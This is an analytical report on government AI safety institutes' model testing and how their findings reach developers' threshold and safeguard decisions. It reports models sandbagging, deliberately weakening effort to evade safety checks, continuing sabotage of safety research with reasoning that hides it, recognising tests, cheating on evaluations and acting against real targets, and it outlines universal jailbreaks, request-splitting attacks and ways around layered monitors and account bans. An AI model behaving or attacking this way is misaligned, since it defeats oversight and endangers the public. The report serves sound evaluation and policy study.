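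Attempts to remove a model's refusals don't always fully succeed. Anthropic had another model review 2,440 transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities, and researchers read the nine it flagged. In two, the version trained not to refuse deliberately limited its effort to evade safety checks on DNA orders. In six others, its reasoning raised the option of refusing, but it went ahead. Anthropic thought the effect on its conclusions was small, which seems reasonable given the numbers. It could identify the hesitation only because it could read the model's reasoning.

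Grey-box access gave UK AISI the same advantage in its alignment tests of Mythos 5. In one test, the institute started the model partway through a task whose earlier steps had already undermined AI safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for two Opus models. When it continued and the earlier steps included written reasoning, its own reasoning did not match its output in 69% of cases. A tester who saw only the output would have had no evidence of this mismatch.

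Reading the record of a test can also show that a model reached the goal by a route the testers didn't intend, in which case its score may not measure the skill they meant to test. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

In 2024, UK AISI asked for more access than it is known to have had. It wanted versions of the model with and without refusals, and the ability to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model. It also wanted regular technical discussions with the developer's own testers, covering those testers' internal results. It did not ask for the weights, the developer's most valuable asset. Most of the list falls within the grey-box level, so a developer could meet much of it without handing them over.

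### The security cost of deeper access

Developers have good reasons to be careful about granting access. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues use this as an example of accidental exposure, one of seven risk categories they match to different kinds of access.

They rate the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, because an attacker could remove safety controls or plant a backdoor. Permission to read the internals carries a high risk of theft. Ordinary queries are safer, but someone who sends enough of them can use the answers to train a copy. Stolen login details or an account that nobody closed can make any kind of access more dangerous.

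The suggested precautions are mostly familiar from computer security. Developers can keep weights inside a protected environment that prevents copying, limit testers to the access they need for a particular evaluation, require hardware keys and make accounts expire automatically. The two sides can agree in advance on staff vetting, data destruction and how quickly to report a breach. Such measures would let a developer grant deeper access for a short period without giving up control of the model.

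The ratings are indicative. They draw on published research and incidents and on workshops with experts, some of them from AI companies. Google, which has an interest in the subject, supported the project. The paper covers private evaluators and excludes government regulators. A state institute may have stronger security than a small company, but it is a more attractive target for foreign spies. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that it restricted sensitive information to named groups, gave companies and testing exercises code names, and regularly hired people to try to break into its systems.

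Logging evaluators' sessions could get in the way of good testing. Hurel and colleagues recommend that the parties log and review these sessions, which would help detect theft. But UK AISI wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests, since a company that can read the questions could train its next model on them. As a possible compromise, a separate security team could hold the logs and open them only after an alarm, but testers would have to trust that team.

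In the July 2026 incident, which involved no theft or leak, agents under test acted against real people and organisations. Hurel and colleagues define model misbehaviour as a separate category but concentrate on risks that people cause, so their ratings give little guidance on it. In October, AISI described changes it had made to the security of its evaluations and acknowledged that work remained. After the incident, Anthropic decided to pause some external cyber evaluations, which suggests that developers will consider whether a tester can contain a model, as well as whether it can keep secrets, when they decide how much access to give.

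### When a model recognises the test

Even with enough time, the right version and deep access, testers may have trouble interpreting their results if the model can detect that it is being tested. It might behave well because it is being observed, or deliberately underperform (which evaluators call sandbagging) to avoid the restrictions that revealing an ability would bring.

Recent models are good at distinguishing records of real use from synthetic copies. UK AISI tested Claude models on pairs of these records, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Mythos 5 was right 84% of the time, compared with 78% for Opus 4.8, 72% for Mythos Preview and 60% for Opus 4.7.

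Mythos 5 almost never mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test. It never did so in one of UK AISI's main evaluations, and did so 1.3% of the time in another. The institute credited new methods for making its scenarios realistic. These methods relied on token probabilities, which Anthropic does not offer the public. But they barely reduced the model's ability to spot a test when asked, so UK AISI could not be confident that good behaviour in its evaluations would continue in real use.

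Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found clear signs that GPT-5.5 suspected an alignment test in 22.1% of samples, up from 17.3% for GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for GPT-5.3 Codex. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 was the first of its models not to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on any task in a particular Apollo set. But in another sandbagging test, it voiced such suspicions in 52% of the samples that gave it a reason to underperform, so it may have performed honestly because it had worked out what Apollo was testing for.

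Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises half the tests, testers will measure a rate of 5%. They can't correct this by doubling the result, because they don't know how often the model recognised a test, and what it writes doesn't reliably show this.

A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use, if the model behaves worse when it thinks nothing is real. Andon Labs, which has models run simulated vending machine businesses, found that Fable 5 used the simulation as an excuse. It considered not paying a customer "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". In replays of the July incident, Mythos 5 likewise often treated its targets as part of the exercise. A model like this will also behave worse in ordinary use if it mistakes that use for a test.

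White-box access gives testers a way to investigate whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic located three patterns in Mythos 5's internal activity that it associated with being tested, and then suppressed them, which an outside tester who can only send queries cannot do. Suppressing one pattern made the model mention tests less often and misbehave somewhat more. Suppressing the other two had weaker effects. Suppressing unrelated patterns as a control sometimes changed the model's behaviour by a similar amount, so the experiment is suggestive at best.

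Anthropic remained fairly confident that it could detect major problems. It argued that earlier models, once in use, had behaved broadly as its tests predicted, and that it could build realistic scenarios from records of its own staff's work with Claude. The track record is useful evidence about common behaviour but weaker evidence about rare, high-stakes situations. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no reliable source of comparable real-world records for those situations.

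Test recognition matters more for some safety framework claims than for others. A model that completes a difficult cyberattack without cheating has shown the ability, whether or not it knew it was being tested. Recognition is a much bigger problem for claims about sabotage by misaligned AI systems, which Anthropic's policy also covers, because those claims are about what a model will choose to do when it thinks the consequences are real.

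## How government findings enter a developer's threshold decision

Even a long test of the right version of a model produces only a measurement. The developer then decides whether the model has reached a capability threshold. A government finding can affect that decision only if it reaches the decision-makers and is relevant to the threshold they are assessing.

### From test results to a determination

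Anthropic first tests several snapshots of a model taken during training. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the company bases its final judgement on the versions it might release and on trends during training. Staff draw on automated tests, trials with human users, attacks by outside experts and assessments by third parties. The company's specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. For Risk Reports, the officer and the chief executive decide jointly.

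A government finding can enter this process as part of the evidence or as a comment on a draft Risk Report. Anthropic promises in its policy to "usually" ask trusted outsiders for such comments. The chief executive and the officer receive any available outside feedback. They must then send the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision, the report and the internal feedback, but the policy does not mention passing on the outside feedback. An institute's objection to their judgement might therefore never reach the board or the Trust.

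OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow a broadly similar sequence.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Can a government finding enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | Automated tests and human trials on several snapshots | Benchmarks and, for GPT-6 Astra, expert-run attacks on hardened systems | Tests against alert thresholds set below the critical level | No |
| Outside tests | Third parties, including governments | Outside evaluators, if OpenAI decides the release warrants them | Outside testers, including UK AISI for some models | Yes, as evidence |
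| Written assessment | Specialists' findings with colleagues' comments | Evidence for the Safety Advisory Group | A safety case, if the model reaches a critical level | Yes, if staff include it |
| Decision | Responsible Scaling Officer, with the chief executive for Risk Reports | Top management, on the group's recommendation | Google's own management | Only through the material the deciders see |
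| Publication | System card and Risk Report | System card | Model card | Yes, if the company includes it |

None of the three frameworks appears to require anyone to answer a government finding, either by accepting it or by explaining why not.

If the right safeguards are already in place, Anthropic may put less effort into determining whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic found it hard to say whether Mythos 5 met this threshold, so it treated the model as though it did and applied the protections. A government test confirming the ability would not have changed that decision.

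In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections as a precaution, without having established that the model required them. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below its threshold for automated research, but conceded that it was getting harder to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model even though it had judged the model to be below the threshold. Anthropic took both precautions without proof that a model had crossed a threshold, so a government institute could in principle prompt such a step just by giving the company reason for doubt.

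Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, but its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet California's SB 53 and other legal requirements, has two cyber tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known methods of attack but still needs human input to complete large-scale operations. A Tier 2 model can conduct operations entirely by itself, develop new offensive capabilities and adapt to maintain its access. Anthropic says that outside testers' input contributes to its risk determinations and launch decisions under this framework, so UK AISI's cyber results bear on a formal threshold.

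### How institutes measure a capability

UK AISI's simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit weaknesses in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The institute sorts them into four levels of difficulty, from tasks for technical people with no security training to tasks for experts, and reports how often a model succeeds at each level.

AISI also compares models with human experts. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it estimates how long an expert would need for each task in its collection. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's results to calculate the length of task the model can complete 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for the best models.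 By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months.

To keep these results comparable over time, UK AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and gives the model only simple software for using tools. The results therefore understate what the newest models can do. Without the token limit, these models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a time. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, which would each take an expert at least eight hours, so those tasks are too easy to measure its full ability.

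Harder tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a long series of attack steps. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system. A newer range, "Doing Life", resembles "The Last Ones" but adds basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine.

For chemical and biological weapons, testers often want to know how much a model helps a person. UK AISI sometimes runs trials with human users, and Anthropic ran a similar trial with Mythos 5. Seven chemists with doctorates had access to the model, while three others had only the internet. They worked separately, and outside experts graded their plans on a common scale. Anthropic found that the model helped significantly compared with the internet alone, although a comparison group of three is very small.

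### Why a score does not settle the threshold

A model that completed the "The Last Ones" range every time could belong in either Anthropic's Tier 1 or Tier 2. Completing the range involves attacking a network without human help, which sounds close to Anthropic's description of Tier 2. But UK AISI gives the model a foothold in the network and a goal. The network's weaknesses are familiar, such as outdated software and reused passwords, and nobody responds when the model sets off an alert. Completing the range therefore shows that the model can work autonomously, but not that it can develop new offensive capabilities or keep its access while defenders try to remove it. The network is also small, whereas Anthropic's description of Tier 1 refers to large-scale operations.

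The same gap exists between these scores and OpenAI's Critical threshold, which concerns hardened real-world systems. There is also no obvious way to convert the time an expert would need into either company's threshold, since neither company defines its threshold in hours.

It is also unclear how reliable a model must be. If it succeeds in three attempts out of ten, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). That might be enough to say that the model "can" carry out the attack. But the calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences, which is true in the test range but unlikely on a guarded network.

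Anthropic makes similar judgements about its own results. Its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model can replace scarce human experts. As a safer substitute for weapons work, it had biologists spend 16 hours using Mythos 5 to design defences against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists outperformed all three teams with plant disease specialists. Expert graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic called this the strongest sign from any single test that the model might meet the higher threshold, but concluded that it did not meet it, mainly because the model was weak at generating open-ended ideas and recovering from critical errors.

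In September 2026, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its upper tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people and no longer seemed able to distinguish between strong models. These objections are reasonable, but a company that can set aside its own test result for such reasons can also set aside a government's.

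The wording of a threshold may not bind the company either. In April 2026, Anthropic's higher weapons threshold referred to "significant help" for certain attackers. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card for Mythos Preview that, on a very literal reading, the model and many others already gave such help. It said it had meant a much larger step and would probably revise the text, which it did in May. If a government tester had reported significant help in April, the finding would have met the threshold's literal wording, but Anthropic had already explained why it would not count the threshold as crossed.

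### Mythos Preview

UK AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks 73% of the time. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. On "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

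Anthropic published very similar findings in its system card, but attributed them only to outside partners. Its description of the ranges almost exactly matches one that UK AISI supplied for the Mythos 5 card two months later, so the institute was probably the source. Anthropic said it had given the model to outside groups, including government organisations, and incorporated their results into its overall risk assessment. It did not explain what difference any particular government result had made.

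UK AISI's findings agreed with Anthropic's own view. In the company's tests, Mythos Preview had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic cited these test results as its reason for restricting the model to selected partners, and stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, so the decision did not rest on a threshold in that policy. UK AISI's findings supported the decision, but there is no public sign that they prompted it.

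The agreement was still useful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that sceptics had accused Anthropic of exaggerating the model's abilities. Developers can have commercial reasons to make a model sound powerful, and UK AISI could check such claims too because it had run the same tests on competing models.

Later tests changed the picture. The table shows how models did on UK AISI's two older ranges.

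| Model | "The Last Ones": complete attacks | "Cooling Tower": complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 of 10 in OpenAI's system card, 3 of 10 in UK AISI's May results | None |
| Mythos 5, early checkpoints | 6 of 10 | None |

The improvement on "The Last Ones" could be luck. The two versions of Mythos Preview succeeded in nine of their 20 attempts. If they were equally capable, the newer one would still get at least six of those nine successes by chance about 18% of the time. The change on "Cooling Tower" is more important. In April, Anthropic's system card presented the model's failure on an industrial range as a limit on its progress. By May, after Anthropic had already given the model to its partners, the newer checkpoint had completed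 "Cooling Tower".

Even the model's original failure on "Cooling Tower" had been only weak evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because, according to AISI, it got stuck in the part that involved ordinary office computing.

### Mythos 5 and the change in Anthropic's risk rating

For Mythos 5, UK AISI again broadly agreed with the developer. It found the model about as capable as Mythos Preview on its cyber tests. No model had finished the 23-step "Doing Life" test. Mythos 5 reached step 21 more consistently than any other model, but Mythos Preview completed slightly more steps on average. Anthropic found a larger improvement on some of its own tests. For example, Mythos 5 produced a working attack on part of the Firefox browser in 88.4% of trials, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview. Either the different tasks or UK AISI's use of early checkpoints could explain the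 discrepancy.

Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1. In explaining the tiers, it cited its internal tests and did not say how UK AISI's results affected the choice. UK AISI described what the model had done but did not say which tier it belonged in. UK AISI's finding is compatible with Anthropic's determination but had no visible effect on it. Anthropic added protections beyond those it thought Tier 1 required, which it attributed to the model's strong performance on "our evaluations".

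UK AISI's alignment results were less favorable to Anthropic. In the institute's tests, Mythos 5 was far more likely than earlier Claude models to continue attempts to sabotage AI safety research that were already under way. Anthropic discussed this behavior in its assessment of the risk from misaligned models, but did not consider it actively dangerous because the testers, not the model, had written the earlier steps. It added that it had seen similar results with previous models. It kept its overall risk rating at "very low", though it judged the risk to be higher than for models before Mythos Preview.

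Anthropic was right that how a model responds to sabotage it did not start is weak evidence about whether it would start any. But AI agents increasingly take over work from other agents, and could inherit harmful steps in the same way. Anthropic's point about previous models is also less reassuring than it sounds, because Mythos 5 continued the sabotage much more often than they did.

By September, Anthropic had changed its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Mythos 5.1. It said recent disclosures of incidents during cyber evaluations had made it less certain. The July incident at UK AISI, in which most of the unsanctioned actions involved Mythos 5, fits this description. However, Anthropic did not say in its summary whose evaluations it meant, and it was also reviewing other security tests of Claude that involved real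 systems. Ticong reported in September that Anthropic had not finished a separate review of UK AISI's transcripts.

This case comes closest to a government test changing a developer's conclusion. If UK AISI did contribute, it was through an accident during a test of hacking ability, not through the alignment tests it had designed for the purpose. The change also affected only the assessed level of risk. Anthropic had already decided that its threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings applied to Mythos 5 and some earlier models.

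### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI placed no model at its Critical cyber threshold before GPT-6 Astra, so it must have judged GPT-5.5 to be below that threshold. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 on undefended cyber ranges, which could not establish whether the model could break into hardened systems. The results therefore did not contradict OpenAI's judgement, and they had no visible effect on it.

With Astra, OpenAI chose the more cautious answer, although Irregular's outside tests had found no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

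UK AISI published its results on Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations four weeks after OpenAI announced the Critical determination, although OpenAI may have heard about them earlier. Either way, the results mostly concern how Astra tends to behave, whereas the Critical cyber threshold concerns what it can do.

Even less public evidence is available for Google DeepMind. The company gave UK AISI access to Gemini 3 before release, but as of late October 2026 AISI had not published a blog post devoted to a Gemini model. Without a published capability result, outsiders cannot tell whether the institute agreed with Google's threshold determination.

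### Whether this amounts to a second opinion

The institutes provide a second measurement, but UK AISI's published findings on Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 did not include a second opinion on whether the developer's threshold determinations were correct. That fits the British government's original position that the institute would not be responsible for release decisions.

METR, a private organisation, tested Mythos 5 and told Anthropic that the model was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" on frontier projects lasting several weeks. This finding addressed much the same question as Anthropic's threshold for automated research, and Anthropic described it as consistent with its own determination. METR also warned that its tasks were too easy to find the upper limit of the model's ability, and that a more confident assessment would need more time and more information from Anthropic.

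Sometimes readers cannot tell whether a government took part. For example, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes an automated research test run by unnamed outside partners. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished machine learning project, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to do what Mythos Preview had done. Anthropic still judged the model to be below its threshold, though with less confidence than for any previous model. It gave most weight to its staff's everyday experience with the model, which suggested that it was not close to replacing senior researchers. Outside testers could not easily check that experience.

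No published account of these decisions describes a government finding that reversed a threshold determination. The accounts cover only a handful of models, most of them Anthropic's, and an institute's influence could easily go unrecorded. If UK AISI warned a company that a draft determination was wrong and the company changed it before publication, readers would see only the final version. To detect the change, they would need the draft, the institute's findings and the dates of both.

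Government testers have had a much more visible effect on safeguards than on threshold decisions. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes ways the two institutes found to get around Anthropic's filters, including attacks that split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic used these findings to improve the filters, which it could do without reconsidering whether the model had crossed a threshold.

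## Government tests of safeguards

An institute's work comes closest to a compliance check when it tests safeguards. A developer that places a model above a threshold has to stop certain people from using it in certain ways, and a tester can play the part of those people and try to use it in those ways.

OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards "must robustly prevent malicious actors" from exploiting unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI's threat model covers well-resourced attackers and smaller operations. If a tester gets Astra to do something OpenAI said the safeguards must prevent, that result needs much less interpretation than a capability score.

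### How a safeguard test works

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and a companion post by Anthropic, both from September 2025, describe the procedure in most detail. The developer begins by giving the testers access and information that no customer or criminal would have. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off particular protections so that the testers could examine the others separately. Anthropic supplied the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, and real-time scores from its filters.

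This help saves time, because the testers don't have to guess which protection caused a refusal.

Testers mainly look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests. A jailbreak can also make the model worse at the task, so the quality of the answers matters too. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes universal jailbreaks that extract forbidden information with almost the same accuracy as a similar model without safeguards.

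OpenAI ran its own automated search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one type of Nvidia chip. It measured both how the best jailbreak affected the model's ability and how well it worked against the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the jailbreak barely affected ability. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cyber tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards in place at the time, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% of the tasks, and after further repairs it solved none.

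Testers usually measure effort in hours of expert work, which is only a rough guide to how long a real attacker would need. Privileged access makes testers faster than an outsider with the same skills, but a hostile government could keep trying for months.

When the testers find a flaw, they report it privately. The developer reproduces it and tries to fix it, and the testers attack again. During its work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025, UK AISI met with OpenAI about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations in response to its findings. Anthropic was in daily contact with the institutes during critical phases.

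### Two years of jailbreaks

By the time of its Trends Report, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. It also compared the biological misuse safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later system's took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The institute expected a novice to need far longer.

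This comparison covers two unnamed systems in one of the best-defended areas. UK AISI found much less progress elsewhere. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and a model with strong safeguards against biological misuse could be much easier to jailbreak in other areas. Some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

Using results from a public competition, the AI Security Institute found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. A safeguard test therefore provides evidence about the developer as well as the model, but readers of the Trends Report cannot use the results to judge any particular company because the report leaves out the names.

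Company accounts of these tests name the products. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on its biological safeguards between May and August 2025. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or by retraining its filters. Some flaws were product settings that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. UK AISI judged that the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end.

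CAISI's best-documented finding concerned the security of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. In July 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown flaws that, in some circumstances, would have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then developed an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The work was valuable, but it protected users from hijackers, while OpenAI's framework is mainly concerned with users who turn a model's dangerous abilities on others. The finding therefore has little bearing on whether OpenAI followed its framework.

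Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and found more weaknesses afterwards. Because of one universal jailbreak, Anthropic concluded that a patch would not be enough and restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. Anthropic also gave the institutes its safeguards reports, so they could compare at least some of its written claims with what the classifiers did.

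Neither institute published a detailed account of this work. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, like NIST's announcement, left the details to the companies. It said the work was meant to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers strengthen their systems, which describes assistance rather than enforcement.

British ministers have since made broader claims. According to Parallel Parliament, Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that UK AISI had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies had addressed before release. A month later, he said that the institute's findings led to changes "reducing the risk from day one". He did not give a number or say how serious the flaws were.

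### The 2026 releases

The results published in 2026 are more specific, and less reassuring.

| System | Who attacked the safeguards | What they found | Position at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, spring | UK AISI | A universal jailbreak for cyber misuse, after six hours | OpenAI had updated the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify the final configuration |
| Claude Fable 5, June | UK AISI | A partial jailbreak for cyber misuse, within hours | UK AISI was still testing |
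| GPT-5.6, July | UK AISI | Universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours | OpenAI had worked to fix the reported ones, but UK AISI expected testers to find more |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Four private teams | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria | OpenAI had taken measures against others it found itself |

GPT-5.6 is the most troubling case. Some of UK AISI's jailbreaks kept working throughout long tasks, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, and did not appear to reduce the model's ability. Four private companies also attacked the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI reported that it had mitigated all their findings before launch. For UK AISI's findings, OpenAI said only that it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks", and UK AISI expected similar ones to be found.

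The tests in the table concern hacking, where harmless and harmful requests are harder to tell apart than in biological misuse, the subject of the seven-hour result in the Trends Report. The hours in the table are therefore not evidence that safeguards have stopped improving since that result.

Astra's results look much better. OpenAI reported that the jailbreaks it already knew about no longer worked on its main cyber test. In a separate test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the biological requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI does not mention a government institute in its description of its jailbreak testing. UK AISI tested Astra before release and may well have attacked its safeguards, but no result from such a test is public, although Astra was the first OpenAI model that needed safeguards fit for the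 Critical threshold.

An institute that receives a model late can still find flaws in its safeguards. But as Ticong pointed out when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing, by then the developer can no longer change the safeguards before launch.

### What a repaired flaw says about adherence

If UK AISI gets past a developer's filter and the developer repairs it the next day, the developer can fairly say that the process worked. If the developer had told the public a week earlier that the filter was effective, that claim was also wrong at the time.

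A flaw is more serious in a released product than in a prototype, because management has already decided that the released product's protections suffice. The developer has not yet claimed this about a prototype, so a flaw found at that stage doesn't contradict the developer's claims. Anthropic wrote that the institutes found weaknesses both before and after deployment, but it did not date the individual flaws, so outsiders can't tell which ones reached the public.

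Even a serious flaw in a released product may not breach the developer's framework. Under the standard in OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), safeguards for a model at the High threshold must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found that GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards met that standard, and OpenAI reported this finding in the document that described UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak. The company reached the same conclusion about GPT-5.6 despite UK AISI's warning that testers would probably find more jailbreaks.

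OpenAI can defend both decisions. It thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and it aims to make attackers "spend considerable time and effort" finding them. UK AISI's experts found jailbreaks in a few hours, but they could see the monitor's reasoning and got instant feedback from the filters, so an ordinary criminal would have taken longer. To call the result a breach, a tester would need to know how many hours OpenAI considers sufficient, and for what kind of attacker, but OpenAI has not published a figure.

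What a test result means depends on which attackers the safeguards are supposed to stop. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns people with basic technical training. An expert who breaks the safeguards has not shown that such a person could, but if the expert fails even with all that help, the novice would very probably fail too. For Astra, OpenAI also has to stop well-resourced attackers, who may be more capable and persistent than a government team with a few days, so it is much less reassuring if that team fails to break the safeguards.

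In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks. Testers would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. The scores combine into a level from 0 to 4, which assessors may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do gets a 0, whatever its other scores.

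An agreed scale would make arguments about "sufficient" protection much easier to settle, especially if a developer promised to keep its products free of known jailbreaks above a certain level. Anthropic's draft includes no such promise. It also measures a jailbreak against the tools available at the time, so a serious flaw can be reclassified as minor without being fixed, because competitors' models have caught up. This is a reasonable way to measure risk, but a fairly lenient test of whether a filter does what its maker claimed.

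The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how far judgements can differ without such a standard. Amazon researchers got past the model's cyber safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor, because weaker models could find the same software flaws and produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests than before. It wrote that CAISI had tested both the new safeguards and the ones Amazon got past, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". But that verdict comes from Anthropic, and without CAISI's own report, outsiders can't see what it tested or how hard it tried.

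### The argument from layers

Anthropic and OpenAI both object to judging their safeguards by the failure of a single one. Anthropic calls its approach "defense in depth". It trains the model to refuse, filters conversations, restricts access to the most dangerous functions and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. No single measure is perfect, but an attacker has to deal with all of them. OpenAI similarly argues that causing severe harm with GPT-5.6 requires a series of successful steps, so stopping any necessary step may be enough to prevent it.

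The argument is sound if the layers fail for different reasons. In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult examples, GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber activity and missed 19.4%. If the model itself wrongly agreed to 10% of harmful requests and the two layers failed independently, about 2% of harmful requests would get through (0.1 × 0.194). If the monitor missed every request that the model wrongly accepted, 10% would get through, the same as with no monitor.

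For biological misuse, OpenAI trained Astra's refusals separately from its filters so that they would be less likely to fail together. But a good universal jailbreak is designed to make both fail at once. With UK AISI's jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 got through long hacking tasks, so the jailbreaks apparently defeated its refusals and its live monitoring at the same time. That is much stronger evidence against the layered system than a jailbreak that defeats only one filter.

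The remaining safeguard is the company's ability to notice an attacker and close the account. OpenAI reported that, late in the 2025 tests, UK AISI's experts triggered many warnings while developing each universal attack. A real attacker would probably have lost access before finishing. If an attack takes 200 flagged attempts and each carries a 2% chance of a ban, the attacker has about a 2% chance of finishing on the first account (0.98²⁰⁰).

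But if the same attacker started again after each ban and kept what they had learned, they would lose only about four accounts on average. Whether that is a serious obstacle depends on how easily a banned person can return, perhaps under someone else's name. UK AISI did not measure this in the 2025 tests because OpenAI had switched off account bans so that the testers could keep working.

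## What the institutes cannot see or compel inside a company

Only OpenAI's records could show how often banned users come back. Much of the other evidence about whether a developer kept its promises is in its own logs, minutes and emails.

The table lists seven parts of adherence that testers do not see. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has a legal right to any of the records listed there, though their unpublished voluntary agreements may grant access to some.

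| What happens out of sight | Record that would show it | What an institute may see anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model inside the company before release | Access lists, approvals, monitoring alerts | The model, if the developer offers it for testing |
| Required tests, run on time or late | Dated test logs, set against the framework's schedule | Any dates the developer publishes |
| Management overruling safety advice | The advisers' written recommendation and management's reply | The final decision |
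| Exceptions to a safeguard | A list of exemptions with reasons, approvals and end dates | An exemption on a route it happens to test |
| Security of the weights | Access logs, results of attempted break-ins | The developer's own description |
| Changes after release | A dated history of models, filters and settings | Some changes, by repeating old tests |
| Incidents | Alerts, incident logs, investigation files | What the developer or a victim reports |

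Some of these records may not exist. An inspector who asked a developer for its list of exceptions would soon learn if there wasn't one, and would probably treat its absence as a finding, but someone who only tested the model would never know.

Records of safety advice matter because the outcome can look the same whether or not the company followed its framework. OpenAI's framework lets management reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, so OpenAI would still be following the framework if the group advised a month's delay and management released the model anyway. It would be breaking the framework if the group had never reviewed the evidence.

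### Models that never reach the public

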